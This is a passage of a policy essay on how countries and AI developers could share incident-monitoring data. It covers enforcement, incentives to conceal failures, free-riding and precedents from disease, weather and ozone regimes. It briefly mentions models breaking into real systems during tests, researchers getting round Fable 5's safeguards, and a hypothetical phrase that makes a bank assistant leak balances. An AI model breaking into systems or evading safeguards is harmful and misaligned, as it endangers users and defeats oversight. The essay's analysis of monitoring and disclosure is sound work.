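If a government withholds safety data, people who have no part in the dispute may be hurt while it waits, whereas withholding a market or a building site mainly affects the two sides in the negotiation.

Suppose a scam costs Kenyans $400,000 a month, and the government refuses to give the developer its evidence until it receives benefits worth $1 million. If the developer gives in after three months, Kenyans have lost $1.2 million to gain $1 million, so the threat isn't worth making even if it is certain to work. If the developer would give in after one month, the threat is worth making only if its chance of success is above 40%. The developer can make the same calculation, and it has little reason to give in to a threat it expects the government to abandon.

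A government might still carry out a threat that hurts its own interests so that others take it more seriously next time. It could also pass a law forbidding its agencies to share data without a contract, so that officials could not give way. Indonesia secured negotiations on a new system by refusing to share flu samples. But a law that makes a threat credible also makes it harder to resume sharing if withholding the data does more harm than expected.

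The moral case for withholding data begins with fairness. A poor country may have no other way to get a rich company's attention, and the company may profit from the data it receives for free. Governments and companies often withhold things for advantage. Few people would be outraged if a developer kept its best model for paying customers, so it seems unfair to demand that only the weaker side be generous.

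This is a strong argument against expecting free labour, but it doesn't justify hiding a known and serious danger. The Tanzanian woman who loses her savings to the same script did not set the terms of the dispute, and neither did the Kenyan victims, whose own government would be using their losses to bargain. When a warning takes almost no effort to give and could prevent serious harm, most moral views hold that whoever has it should give it. A developer that held back a repair because a ministry had stopped sending reports would be doing the same wrong, usually with less excuse.

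A government can meet this duty and keep some leverage by withholding only work it has not yet done. It could immediately warn the developer and the public about the Swahili scripts, but decline to interview victims, build new tests or open its payment system unless it is paid.

Free warnings do, to some extent, give away the most valuable part of the contribution, which is another reason to fund the fraud desk's team in advance. A yearly payment doesn't depend on how alarming the last report was, so the desk has no reason to delay a warning while someone negotiates its price.

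The parties would also have to agree on what is serious enough to report unconditionally. Existing legal definitions could leave out the Swahili phone scam because each victim loses little. If the threshold were based on combined losses from the same failure, the fraud desk would have to send a warning once the total became large.

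## Enforcing delivery and honest reporting

In many benefit-sharing bargains, the contributor hands over its material now and gets the main benefit later, possibly in a crisis when everyone wants the same thing. Suppose Kenya sends a developer three years of incident reports in return for priority use of a strong cyber-defence model in an emergency. When a wave of attacks comes, the developer might give its computing capacity to customers who pay more, because it already has the reports and has less reason to keep its promise. In 2009, rich governments similarly put their own citizens first when distributing flu vaccine.

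Paying first creates the opposite problem, because a ministry that already has its money can let the reporting lapse. Each side therefore needs some assurance that the other will keep its part of the bargain.

### Contracts, deposits and instalments

The two sides can sign a contract before any data move, while neither knows when it will need the other, but someone still has to enforce it. The WHO's influenza contracts differ in how they handle disputes. Morich and colleagues report that the contract with Denka Seiken, a Japanese vaccine maker, provides for arbitration in Geneva under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce. An arbitrator is a private judge whose decision both sides agree to accept and courts in most countries will enforce. Other contracts rely on non-binding conciliation, or try conciliation before arbitration.

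An arbitrator may take a year or more to decide, and compensation by then doesn't replace a model that a hospital needed during an attack. Morich and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect even the WHO to pursue wealthy companies routinely. They would begin with conciliation or mediation, keep tougher measures for bad faith and major breaches, and use suspension of access as pressure. They also would not let companies use a pandemic emergency as an excuse for not delivering. An AI contract could likewise rule out a surge in demand or a large cyberattack as an excuse.

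A contributor to AI monitoring can suspend future work, but it can't take back reports it has already sent, so it should avoid letting the developer build up a large debt. If a five-person team costs $150,000 a year and the developer pays at the end of three years, the contributor has $450,000 at risk. If the developer pays every quarter, the contributor never has more than $37,500 at risk, and a developer that skips a payment saves little and loses the next quarter's reports.

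The developer could also deposit the money with a third party, such as a development bank, which would pay the fraud desk once the desk met agreed conditions. A bank clerk should be able to check these conditions, for example by confirming that the quarterly report arrived in the right format. If the bank had to judge how valuable the report was, it would soon be drawn into disputes between the developer and the desk. Computing credits are harder to hold on deposit, because a credit is only the developer's promise to run a model later. If the developer withdraws the model, the credits become useless, so the contract should fix their cash value in advance.

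A developer can't deliver an emergency benefit in instalments, but it can set up part of it early. It could give the contributor's security team accounts and a small monthly allowance for using the model now, and agree on how much the allowance will rise in an emergency. If the developer doesn't keep its word, the team will probably find out before an emergency.

Governments can also make delivery a condition of market entry, as Knowledge Ecology International proposes for pandemic products. Kenya's central bank could let its approval of an AI assistant lapse when the developer misses a payment. The bank wouldn't need a foreign court to do this, but Kenyan banks that did nothing wrong would lose the assistant, so the regulator would probably do it only after a serious default. Frequent cash payments are a more dependable safeguard for a small contributor because they don't require anyone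 to win a case.

### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

These safeguards assume that the developer is free to deliver, but its home government can forbid delivery. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

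Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) quotes a copy obtained by Bloomberg. The letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company did not comply.

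The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, though Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the legal definition excludes lawful permanent residents. Americans could still use both models under the order, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

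| Date in 2026 | What the US government did | Who could then use the models |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Required a licence for access by any foreign national | No customers, because Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans |
| 26 June | Dropped the requirement for Mythos 5 for listed "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own | A set of US organisations, for Mythos 5 only |
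| 30 June | Dropped the requirement for both models | Everyone, for Fable 5, from 1 July; US partners for Mythos 5, with foreign partners to follow |

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the second letter, and Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the third. The controls lasted 18 days.

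The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the method made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same software flaws, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the one working attack.

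Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the method in over 99% of cases. It also promised the US government expanded early access to future models, threat reports before publication, and computing power for government tests. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the 26 June letter, which cites "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. Some of this cooperation began nearly two years earlier, so the order doesn't explain all of it. Even so, a government that could stop a release got much of what a monitoring bargain is meant to secure.

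The order's legal basis was new. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. S&P Global (2026) reports that in July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that no interagency review had taken place and none was required. Even if the order was unlawful, a contributor could not have relied on a court to restore access as quickly as the order ended it.

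### Promising access that a government can stop

A contract with Anthropic would not have kept a foreign contributor connected in June, because a company can normally refuse to do what the law forbids. Losing access for eighteen days, about 5% of a year, is a small loss for routine software checks but could be a large one for a country under attack. On 12 June, nobody outside the government could know how long the order would last. Some foreign partners waited much longer. The EU's cybersecurity agency got Mythos 5 only in September, though the order may not have been the only reason.

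Government pressure affected OpenAI as well as Anthropic. In late June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners after a government request, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). A contributor that takes one benefit from each company therefore still depends on a single government.

Such orders can interrupt the monitoring as well as the reward for it. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that limits on foreign access also shut out other countries' AI safety institutes and weaken the evidence needed in a shared crisis. For example, a Kenyan institute that had agreed to test Fable 5 in Swahili could not have done so between 12 and 30 June.

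If an export order blocks the promised model, the contract could require the developer to pay the cash value of the lost access for each day of the interruption and to provide its best model that is still legal to supply. In June that would have been an older Claude model. The contributor's routine duties could also pause, though it should still send urgent warnings. Benefits already delivered are safer still, since an export order can't remove an evaluator's training or stop a downloaded open-weight model from running.

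The home government could also join the bargain and promise to exempt named monitoring institutions. The 26 June list of trusted partners is a precedent for the mechanism, although Chatham House notes that everyone on it was American. A government can break such a promise too, and a small country has little recourse if it does. An access benefit is therefore a reasonable supplement to money and training but a poor basis for the whole bargain.

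### Why a country might hide an outbreak

Developers also have to trust contributors. A developer that pays for incident reports can't easily tell whether a country had few incidents or concealed its worst one. Health economists have studied the same problem in the reporting of disease outbreaks.

In Malani and Laxminarayan (2007), in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, the model has three players: a country that may have an outbreak, its trading partners and the WHO. The WHO first offers to subsidise disease surveillance, and the country decides how much of its own money to add. If the country then detects an outbreak, it chooses whether to report it. A report brings medical aid from the WHO, which makes a full epidemic less likely, but it also brings trade restrictions from partners trying to protect themselves. The country reports if:

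*S* ≤ [*p*(0) − *p*(*c*)] × *y*

Here *S* is what the restrictions cost the country, *p*(0) is the chance of an epidemic without aid, *p*(*c*) is the chance with an amount of aid *c*, and *y* is the harm an epidemic would do at home. Suppose an epidemic would cost the country $1 billion, and aid cuts the chance of one from 40% to 10%. The aid is then worth $300 million on average, and the country reports only if it expects to lose no more than that in trade. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, it lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in health and productivity.

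The surveillance subsidy does not affect whether a country reports an outbreak. The country decides after the laboratory has found the outbreak, and the subsidy is spent whether or not it reports. A monitoring bargain that pays for an AI fraud desk could fail for the same reason, since the desk may get better at finding failures without making its ministry more willing to disclose them.

Promises of aid are also weak in this model. After a report, the WHO will send whatever amount best contains the outbreak, so it can't credibly threaten to send less or promise more. A binding contract that fixed the reward beforehand would partly solve this problem.

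Better detection can give a country less reason to report an outbreak, or even to look for one, because a positive result from a more reliable test alarms trading partners more and they respond more harshly. But partners may also restrict trade with a country they merely suspect of having an undetected outbreak. That encourages honesty, because the country loses some trade whether it reports or not.

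### A simpler version with numbers

Governments and companies can conceal AI failures too, and a simplified rule helps to compare the remedies. A contributor reports when:

*B* − *S* ≥ −*qL*

*B* is the benefit of reporting, including any harm that a quick repair prevents, and *S* is the loss that reporting causes. If the contributor stays silent, *q* is the chance that someone discovers the failure anyway, and *L* is the loss if they do.

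If *B* = 20, *S* = 50, *q* = 0.3 and *L* = 60, reporting leaves the contributor 30 worse off, while silence leaves it 18 worse off on average, so the contributor conceals the failure. The table changes one value at a time and assumes that a contributor reports when both options leave it equally well off.

| Change | Result of reporting | Average result of concealing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −30 | −18 | Conceal |
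| *B* rises to 32 | −18 | −18 | Report |
| *q* rises to 0.5 | −30 | −30 | Report |
| *S* falls to 38 | −18 | −18 | Report |
| *L* rises to 100 | −30 | −30 | Report |

Raising the penalty requires no payment to the contributor, but it gives the contributor more reason to hide the evidence. If a bank responds to an *L* of 100 by deleting logs, and this cuts *q* to 0.2, the expected penalty for silence is only 20 and the bank conceals again.

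Journalists and other outsiders can raise *q*. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* (a study of global outbreak reporting) links both to faster reporting, though countries with a free press may also have better laboratories. A developer should therefore be more cautious about a run of failure-free reports from a country where reporters can't investigate banks.

### South Africa and the Omicron travel bans

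*S* can be large even when a country does what others ask of it. In November 2021, South African scientists detected the Omicron variant of COVID-19 and quickly published its genetic sequence. Other governments responded by banning flights from southern Africa. In *International Rules on Health Data Sharing for a New Pandemic Agreement*, Holzscheiter and Weickardt Soares write that South Africa was "maximally sanctioned" for meeting its duty to share data.

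South Africa's foreign ministry called the Omicron travel bans "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing", according to Daily Monitor's *S. Africa punished for detecting Omicron Covid variant*. The foreign minister, Naledi Pandor, said her immediate concern was the damage to families, tourism and business (SAnews, *SA engaging countries imposing travel bans*, 2021). South Africa also feared that other countries would hesitate to report new variants, according to Inquirer's *South Africa dismayed at 'punishment' for honesty over Omicron variant*.

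Governments that closed their borders did so against the WHO's advice, though they could argue that they were protecting their own people from a variant nobody yet understood. Whatever the motive, a ban can discourage reporting. South Africa did report, so its case shows that a country can be penalized for honesty, but it does not prove that other countries will stay silent.

AI failures could bring similar losses. A bank that admits its AI assistant sent money to the wrong accounts may lose customers, and patients may sue a hospital. A developer might withdraw its Swahili service instead of repairing it, leaving the country that reported the fault without a product its neighbours still have.

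### What meningitis reports reveal about rewards

Data from 54 African countries suggest that governments respond to such incentives. Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, studied meningitis reports to the WHO before and after two policy changes. In 1988, after an outbreak linked to the Hajj, Saudi Arabia began requiring pilgrims to be vaccinated. The vaccine cost $55, which was too expensive for many, and governments had reason to fear that reporting cases would draw attention to their pilgrims. In 1996, the WHO and its partners started supplying subsidised vaccine to countries that could show that weekly cases had passed an epidemic threshold.

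Under the Saudi rule, an additional 5% of countries stopped reporting cases each year, compared with the earlier trend. After the vaccine scheme began, about 6% more countries reported each year. Reporting of measles, which neither policy covered, did not change direction in the same way. Countries outside Africa's "meningitis belt" could more plausibly claim to have no outbreak, and their reporting fell most steeply after 1988. That fits the simplified rule, because hiding an outbreak is safer where others are less likely to suspect one.

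When the vaccine scheme began, the WHO also standardised how countries reported meningitis, which could explain some of the rise. But Laxminarayan and colleagues expected better methods to help most inside the belt, and the rise was larger outside it. They caution that this kind of study cannot prove cause and effect.

This study is better evidence for rewarding contributors than the influenza framework, because a country had to report to get the vaccine, and the vaccine was useful in the outbreak the country had just reported. The closest AI equivalent would be a developer that responds to a well-documented report by quickly fixing the problem and helping the victims. But the study measured only whether countries reported any cases, so it can't establish how accurate their reports were.

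### When payment attracts the wrong reports

A flat fee per report attracts trivial reports first. In the example above, a payment of 20 doesn't cover the 50 a contributor would lose by admitting a serious failure, but it is more than enough to get them to report a chatbot's spelling mistake, which costs nothing to admit.

Paying for reports can also attract false ones. Suppose a developer pays $200 per report, and a false report takes $20 of staff time to write. If the penalty for being caught, including repayment, is $1,000, a dishonest contributor gains by cheating unless checks catch more than 18% of false reports. Contributors may also exaggerate when no cash is involved. Saak and Hennessy (2016), in *A model of reporting and controlling outbreaks by public health agencies*, note that when higher authorities can't help everyone, local health agencies may request help strategically. A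 ministry competing for a developer's few engineers would be similarly tempted to describe every fault as an emergency.

Audits are good at detecting widespread fabrication. If 100 of 1,000 reports are false, an auditor who checks 50 at random has a better than 99% chance of picking at least one false report. But checking reports can't reveal failures that were left out of them, so the auditor also has to sample the original logs or complaint files. To avoid exporting private records, a local data-protection authority could choose the sample and watch the search. The auditor could also plant known errors in a copy of the logs and count how many the local team finds.

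Paying for staff, training and record-keeping removes the reward for padding reports, because the team earns the same whether it finds two failures or twenty. But as Malani and Laxminarayan's model implies, it gives a ministry no reason to disclose an embarrassing failure. It may also pay people to find very little. *From habits of attrition to modes of inclusion* (a review of disease reporting by private practitioners) suggests commissioning surveillance from large private hospitals under closely monitored contracts with performance incentives. An AI developer could similarly pay monitoring salaries up front and renew the contract if audits found the records complete, however many failures they contained.

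Protection from penalties reduces *S* directly. In American aviation, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to NASA can usually avoid a fine or suspension. A banking regulator could offer similar protection to a bank that reports an AI failure quickly and helps to fix it. The protection should not cover recklessness or cancel customers' right to compensation, so it would reduce the bank's losses without eliminating them. Governments could also promise not to respond to a single report by banning all of the reporting country's services. Resources' *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks* recommends something similar for disease outbreaks, with sanctions proportional to the outbreak's size at the time the country reports it.

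Compensation would instead raise *B*. *Bringing together emerging and endemic zoonoses surveillance*, a paper on diseases that spread from animals to people, mentions a proposed global fund for countries that report outbreaks. Such a fund would need cash on hand, and would have had to pay $790 million for Peru's cholera losses alone. Most AI incidents would cost less, but a promise to cover every lost customer would invite inflated claims. For routine monitoring, salaries combined with audits and legal protection seem safer than a fee for each report.

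### Who checks the developer?

A developer also has reasons to conceal failures. Admitting one can lead to lawsuits and lost customers, and others may be unlikely to discover it because the developer holds the logs. Yet a contributor that accepts repairs and warnings in return for participating has to trust the developer's claim that it has fixed a fault or found no others.

Contributors can check some repairs themselves. If a developer says its hosted model no longer writes the mobile-money script, testers in Nairobi can send the original request and many variations of it. But only an AI safety institute or independent auditor with access to the logs can check a claim that the fault affected only twelve users. A fund that serves both sides should choose and pay the auditor, because an auditor who depends on the developer for the next contract has a reason to be lenient.

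The European Commission has stronger tools. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission had gained the power on 2 August to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine developers. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the AI Act, the Commission can also demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and fine a developer for supplying incorrect or misleading information.

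For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. Even at a 10% chance of discovery, the expected fine could reach €60 million, hundreds of times the yearly cost of the Kenyan fraud desk's team. Actual fines may be much smaller, but the threat is still far greater than that of losing one contributor's reports. However, the Commission can't fine a foreign ministry that hides failures. The other parties to a bargain can do little except suspend the ministry's benefits.

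Fining companies that come forward can also discourage honest reporting. Several developers disclosed this summer that their models had broken into real systems during tests, and in some cases no law clearly required the disclosure. If a regulator fined such a company as heavily as one it had caught hiding a break-in, other developers would have less reason to report theirs. The penalty for concealing a failure should therefore be well above the penalty for the failure itself.

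A bargain could make the Commission's checks more effective. The Commission can demand a developer's records, but it may not know which incident to ask about. If Kenya signed a confidentiality arrangement with the Commission, officials could compare Kenyan incident files with the developer's reports. Leaving out an incident would be riskier for a developer that knew someone else might have a record of it. The comparison would work best for serious failures that also occur in Europe.

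## Free-riding when the safety gain reaches everyone

Even if both sides can be trusted to keep a bargain, a country may do better by staying out of it. When Kenya's fraud desk reports the Swahili phone script and the developer repairs its hosted model, people in Tanzania and Congo get the same protection. Leaving the fault in place for countries that sent no reports would take the developer extra work, and criminals there could use the unrepaired model to write scripts aimed at Kenyans. Tanzania therefore gets a safer model without paying for a fraud desk. Economists call this free-riding, which means enjoying a shared good without contributing to it.

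### Why ten countries might all decline

Suppose ten countries can each join a monitoring scheme. Contributing costs a country 4 units and makes AI models safer, which is worth 1 unit to each of the ten. The group gains 10 units from every contribution, but the contributor gets back only 1 of the 4 it spent, so it ends up 3 units worse off than if it had stayed out.

Each country does better by not contributing, whatever the others do. If all ten countries contribute, each receives 10, gives up 4 and is left with 6. A country that drops out still receives 9 from the others' contributions and gives up nothing. If every country reasons this way, nobody contributes and each ends up with 0 instead of 6.

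A reward reserved for contributors changes the choice if it is worth at least 3 (assuming that a country contributes when both options leave it equally well off). Rewards can leak, however. If non-contributors get half of the reward anyway, only the other half depends on contributing, so the reward must be worth at least 6. In general, the reward *R* must satisfy:

*R* ≥ (*c* − *b*) / (1 − *s*)

Here *c* is the cost of contributing, *b* is the contributor's own share of the safety gain, and *s* is the fraction of the reward that outsiders receive anyway. If outsiders get 90% of the reward, it must be worth 30. If they get all of it, no reward of that kind is large enough.

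Ten rewards of 3 cost 30 units, while ten contributions produce 100 units of safety, so the rewards are worth paying for. But if the rewards depend on voluntary payments from the ten countries, each has the same reason to decline as before. The money has to come from someone with more at stake, such as a developer or a large government, or from a compulsory charge.

Real countries also differ in how much they gain. A country whose own share of the benefit was 5 would contribute without any reward. This may be why most governments sent flu samples for decades without being rewarded. For AI, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* lists "incentivizing participation" among the key challenges for a body that sets global safety standards.

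### Total effort, the weakest link and the best shot

In the ten-country example, every contribution adds the same amount of safety. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that many shared goods work differently. He imagined a round island where each resident builds the sea wall along their own land. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so everyone's safety depends on the weakest participant. Missile defence depends on the best participant, because one successful shot is enough.

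Scott Barrett applied the distinction to global problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Limiting climate change depends on the total effort of all countries, eradicating smallpox depended on the last country that still had cases, and deflecting an asteroid would depend on the single best attempt.

The difference matters to anyone deciding whom to pay. Suppose three countries make efforts of 9, 5 and 1 units, and a funder can pay for 2 more.

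| Protection depends on | Protection now | If the strongest country gets the money | If the weakest country gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 15 | 17 | 17 |
| The weakest participant | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| The best participant | 9 | 11 | 9 |

When a failure is equally likely everywhere, the value of deployment telemetry depends on total effort across countries, so a funder should buy sessions wherever they are cheapest. If the failure occurs only in one language or payment system, the funder has to pay the country that uses that language or system.

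Incident data are closer to a best-shot good, because once one country's report lets the developer reproduce a fault, a second report of the same fault adds much less. But nobody knows which country will see the next fault first, and different countries see different faults. It therefore makes sense to pay several fraud desks to be ready, even though most will contribute nothing to any particular repair.

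Participation in evaluations can be a best-shot good, where the benefit to everyone depends on the best single effort, or a weakest-link good, where it depends on the worst. Testing whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon is a best-shot good, because one expert team with good access can do it for everyone. A second team can catch mistakes, but twenty less expert teams would add little. Most countries will free-ride on such a test, and this does no harm as long as someone runs it.

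Testing safeguards in different languages is closer to a weakest-link good, since a criminal can translate a request into whichever language has the weakest safeguards. In the newest models, the weak point may be an overlooked local scam rather than a language. Either way, the funder should pay for testing where the least is being done, which may mean paying for training and salaries first.

### A threat-sharing programme with few givers

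Since 2016, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has run Automated Indicator Sharing, a free programme that passes on technical signs of cyberattacks, such as the address of a malicious server. Companies, public bodies and foreign governments can join. Participants that only receive these indicators get the same public feed as those that supply them.

Very few participants shared indicators with CISA, which is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020) found that 2 of 188 participants did so in 2017, and 9 of 252 in 2018. CISA supplemented the pool with commercial and government data.

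The figures for later years come from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

| Year | Participants | Indicators shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

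The indicator counts are rough. They combine several feeds that can contain the same indicator, and the DHS Office of Inspector General could not validate CISA's figures for 2019 and 2020 (*Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act*, 2022).

Single participants caused the largest swings in the total. It collapsed in 2022 because a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped sharing. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* attributes the agency's departure to unspecified security concerns about transferring the data. The total recovered in 2024 because a cybersecurity company joined that March and supplied 89% of the indicators in the public feed and 83% of those in the federal one. Without that company, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million.

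The inspector general mainly blamed CISA, not free-riding. In 2017 and 2018 the programme had no dedicated staff, and by 2018 its manager spent only a fifth of her time on it. The Record reports that CISA paused its outreach in May 2022 without explanation, and that one major organisation discovered the programme only through its own research. CISA officials listed other obstacles, including incompatible software. Some federal agencies did not want to spend staff time preparing data for outsiders, and others thought they had nothing unique to offer.

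These explanations are compatible with free-riding. Whoever prepares an indicator does the work while others get most of the benefit, so even a small technical obstacle may deter the preparer. But free-riding can't explain why the receivers left too. The number of participants fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024, and a free-rider has no reason to leave a free service it finds useful.

Poor data probably drove some participants away. In the 2020 report, 11 of the 17 participants interviewed complained that the indicators lacked the context needed to act on them. Having too few suppliers made the pool less useful, so it attracted fewer members. For AI monitoring, this is good evidence that free access alone does not produce contributors, but it is little evidence of how well a reward reserved for contributors would work, because CISA never tried one.

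The law behind the programme reduces the legal risk of sharing by protecting companies from some lawsuits, including antitrust claims. It expired on 30 September 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Cyber Tip-Sharing Platform to Stay Online if Law Lapses* (2025) reported that CISA had decided to keep the platform running anyway. Congress later revived the protections, and Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* describes a series of short extensions. The current one ends on 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Banks and utilities want the protections to last until 2035.

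Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) quotes Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share cyber threat data. He has not seen "too much change" in sharing, but thinks uncertainty about the law may have discouraged new organisations from starting. He also wants the law to cover AI threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

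Gekker and colleagues consulted leaders and experts, who thought such sharing very important for AI security but ranked it only sixth in cost-effectiveness. The American programme's record supports that ranking, as CISA estimated that the programme cost an average of $1 million a month to run.

### Paying poorer countries for weather data

Weather forecasters have a similar problem, because observations from one country improve forecasts in others. *Scaling Up at SOFF* (2023) calls the collection and sharing of this data an "important global public good". Members of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) have agreed on a basic set of observations that every country must produce and exchange (Repnik, 2026, *Innovating ways to support developing countries*). But this duty does not come with money for weather stations, and WMO's *SOFF in Action* reports that nearly 90% of the required observations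 are still missing across 77 of the poorest countries and small island states.

The Systematic Observations Financing Facility (SOFF), a United Nations fund, began work in 2022 to fill these gaps. An experienced weather service from another country first helps the recipient work out what it lacks, and the fund then pays for stations and training. It is also meant to help with long-term running costs. According to its brochure, SOFF will provide "results-based finance" that depends on the data reaching the international exchange, so it measures success by the data a country shares rather than the equipment it buys.

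By April 2026, the fund had approved $126 million for stations and training in 23 countries, according to SOFF's *Annual Programme Narrative Progress Report* (2026). Rwanda had gone from one station that met the international standard to four. In experiments, a European forecasting centre found that filling the gaps could reduce forecast errors by over 30% in Africa and by up to 20% in the Pacific islands.

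More than 100 countries have asked for support, so paying contributors attracts them. It is too early to know whether they will keep sending data, because the phase that funds continued sharing has not begun. Equipment has also been slow to arrive. In the Solomon Islands, for example, workers first had to clear Second World War munitions from the building sites.

### Pooling data from nuclear test monitors

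The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty instead gives its members the pooled data. Its monitoring network has more than 300 stations in about 90 countries, which listen for underground, underwater and atmospheric explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles. The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna. Every signatory can use the raw data and the centre's analysis, whether or not it hosts a station. Members pay for the network through compulsory dues based on the United Nations scale, so a rich country can't leave others to pay its share.

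The monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, although the treaty has never entered into force. Access to the data is especially valuable to small countries that could not build their own worldwide network. Outsiders get some of the benefit, because they learn of large explosions from the news and public earthquake monitors, but they don't get the full data.

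The reward has not persuaded India, Pakistan or North Korea to sign, probably because joining would mean giving up nuclear tests, a much greater sacrifice than hosting a station. An AI scheme that required only monitoring would be easier to join than one that also limited what countries could build.

### A fund and trade restrictions for the ozone layer

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields people everywhere from ultraviolet light. A country that kept using the chemicals would have enjoyed the protection that others paid for. The protocol therefore restricted trade with countries that stayed out, covering the chemicals and some products containing them. In 1990 its members also agreed to set up a fund to pay the extra costs of poorer countries, which had longer to comply. China and India, which had refused to join without financial help,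 joined soon afterwards.

In the ten-country example, a country that would lose 2 units of trade by staying out needs a reward of only 1 to join. The threat also grows as more countries join, because staying out then means losing trade with nearly everyone rather than with a few small countries. Barrett emphasises this tipping effect. Every country eventually joined, and they have since phased out about 99% of the chemicals.

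The ozone treaty had some advantages that AI monitoring lacks. Companies were developing substitutes for the chemicals, and the United States expected to gain from cutting its own use even if others did not follow. Customs officers could also inspect goods such as refrigerators, which is easier than checking a country's incident reporting.

| Design | What participants provide | What outsiders miss | What outsiders get anyway | Result |
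|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather fund | Regular observations | Money and technical help | Better forecasts | Over 100 requests for support; too early to judge long-term sharing |
| Test-ban network | Station sites, dues and a promise not to test | Raw data and analysis | News of large explosions | Detected six North Korean tests; three nuclear-armed states never signed |
| Ozone treaty | Cuts in harmful chemicals | Trade, and money for poorer countries | A healthier ozone layer | Every country joined |

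Trade restrictions would be a poor way to make Kenya or Tanzania report AI incidents. Cutting a country's hospitals off from AI tools would punish patients for their ministry's failure, and might leave the ministry with less to report. The weather fund is a better model for poorer contributors, because their main obstacle is cost. Restrictions on market access make more sense against developers, which can afford to take part and have customers to lose.

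### Should non-contributors get the warnings?

Reserving warnings for contributors would strengthen the incentive to join, but it would leave everyone else exposed. Suppose joining must bring a contributor benefits worth 3 units, and the warnings are worth 2. Training and salaries then need to be worth only 1 unit if the warnings are reserved for contributors, but the full 3 if everyone gets them.

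Sharing warnings with everyone therefore adds 2 units to the price of recruiting each contributor. If the 4-unit contribution is a fraud-desk team costing $150,000 a year, the extra 2 units come to $75,000 per country, or $750,000 a year for ten countries. That is less than twice what the Swahili phone scam took from its victims in the earlier example. For serious failures, paying the extra is much better than letting people lose their savings or receive the wrong medicine because their government did not join.

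Contributors have a selfish reason to warn countries that don't contribute. If Tanzanian banks don't know about an attack, criminals can take over accounts there and use them to move money stolen in Kenya. Some contributors may still object that a country that does nothing will get every warning for free. They are right that this is unfair, but the people who would be harmed without a warning mostly had no say in their government's decision not to contribute.

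The obvious compromise is to share urgent warnings with everyone and reserve the other benefits for contributors. The weather fund works much like this, since the data improve everyone's forecasts while the money goes to participating countries. The American cyber programme shows the risk of sharing warnings without rewarding contributors. Few participants contributed information, as everyone received the same feed and the programme had little else to offer contributors.

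The compromise depends on a good definition of "urgent". If contributors decide what counts, they may classify too few warnings as urgent to protect the value of membership. It would be safer to agree on the criteria in advance and let an AI safety institute apply them, with a deadline after which a warning goes to everyone by default.

A warning can go to everyone without including the details of the flaw. Suppose a tester finds a phrase that makes a bank's AI assistant reveal other customers' balances. Banks everywhere need to know to switch off balance enquiries until they have installed a repair, but only the people making and checking the repair need the phrase. They should be chosen for their ability to fix the problem and keep a secret, whether or not their country contributes.

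Contributors would still receive money, training and full test results, which spread to non-contributors much less than warnings do. For example, a neighbouring country that contributed nothing could hear about a flaw on the radio, but it couldn't use Kenya's grant to pay its own testers.

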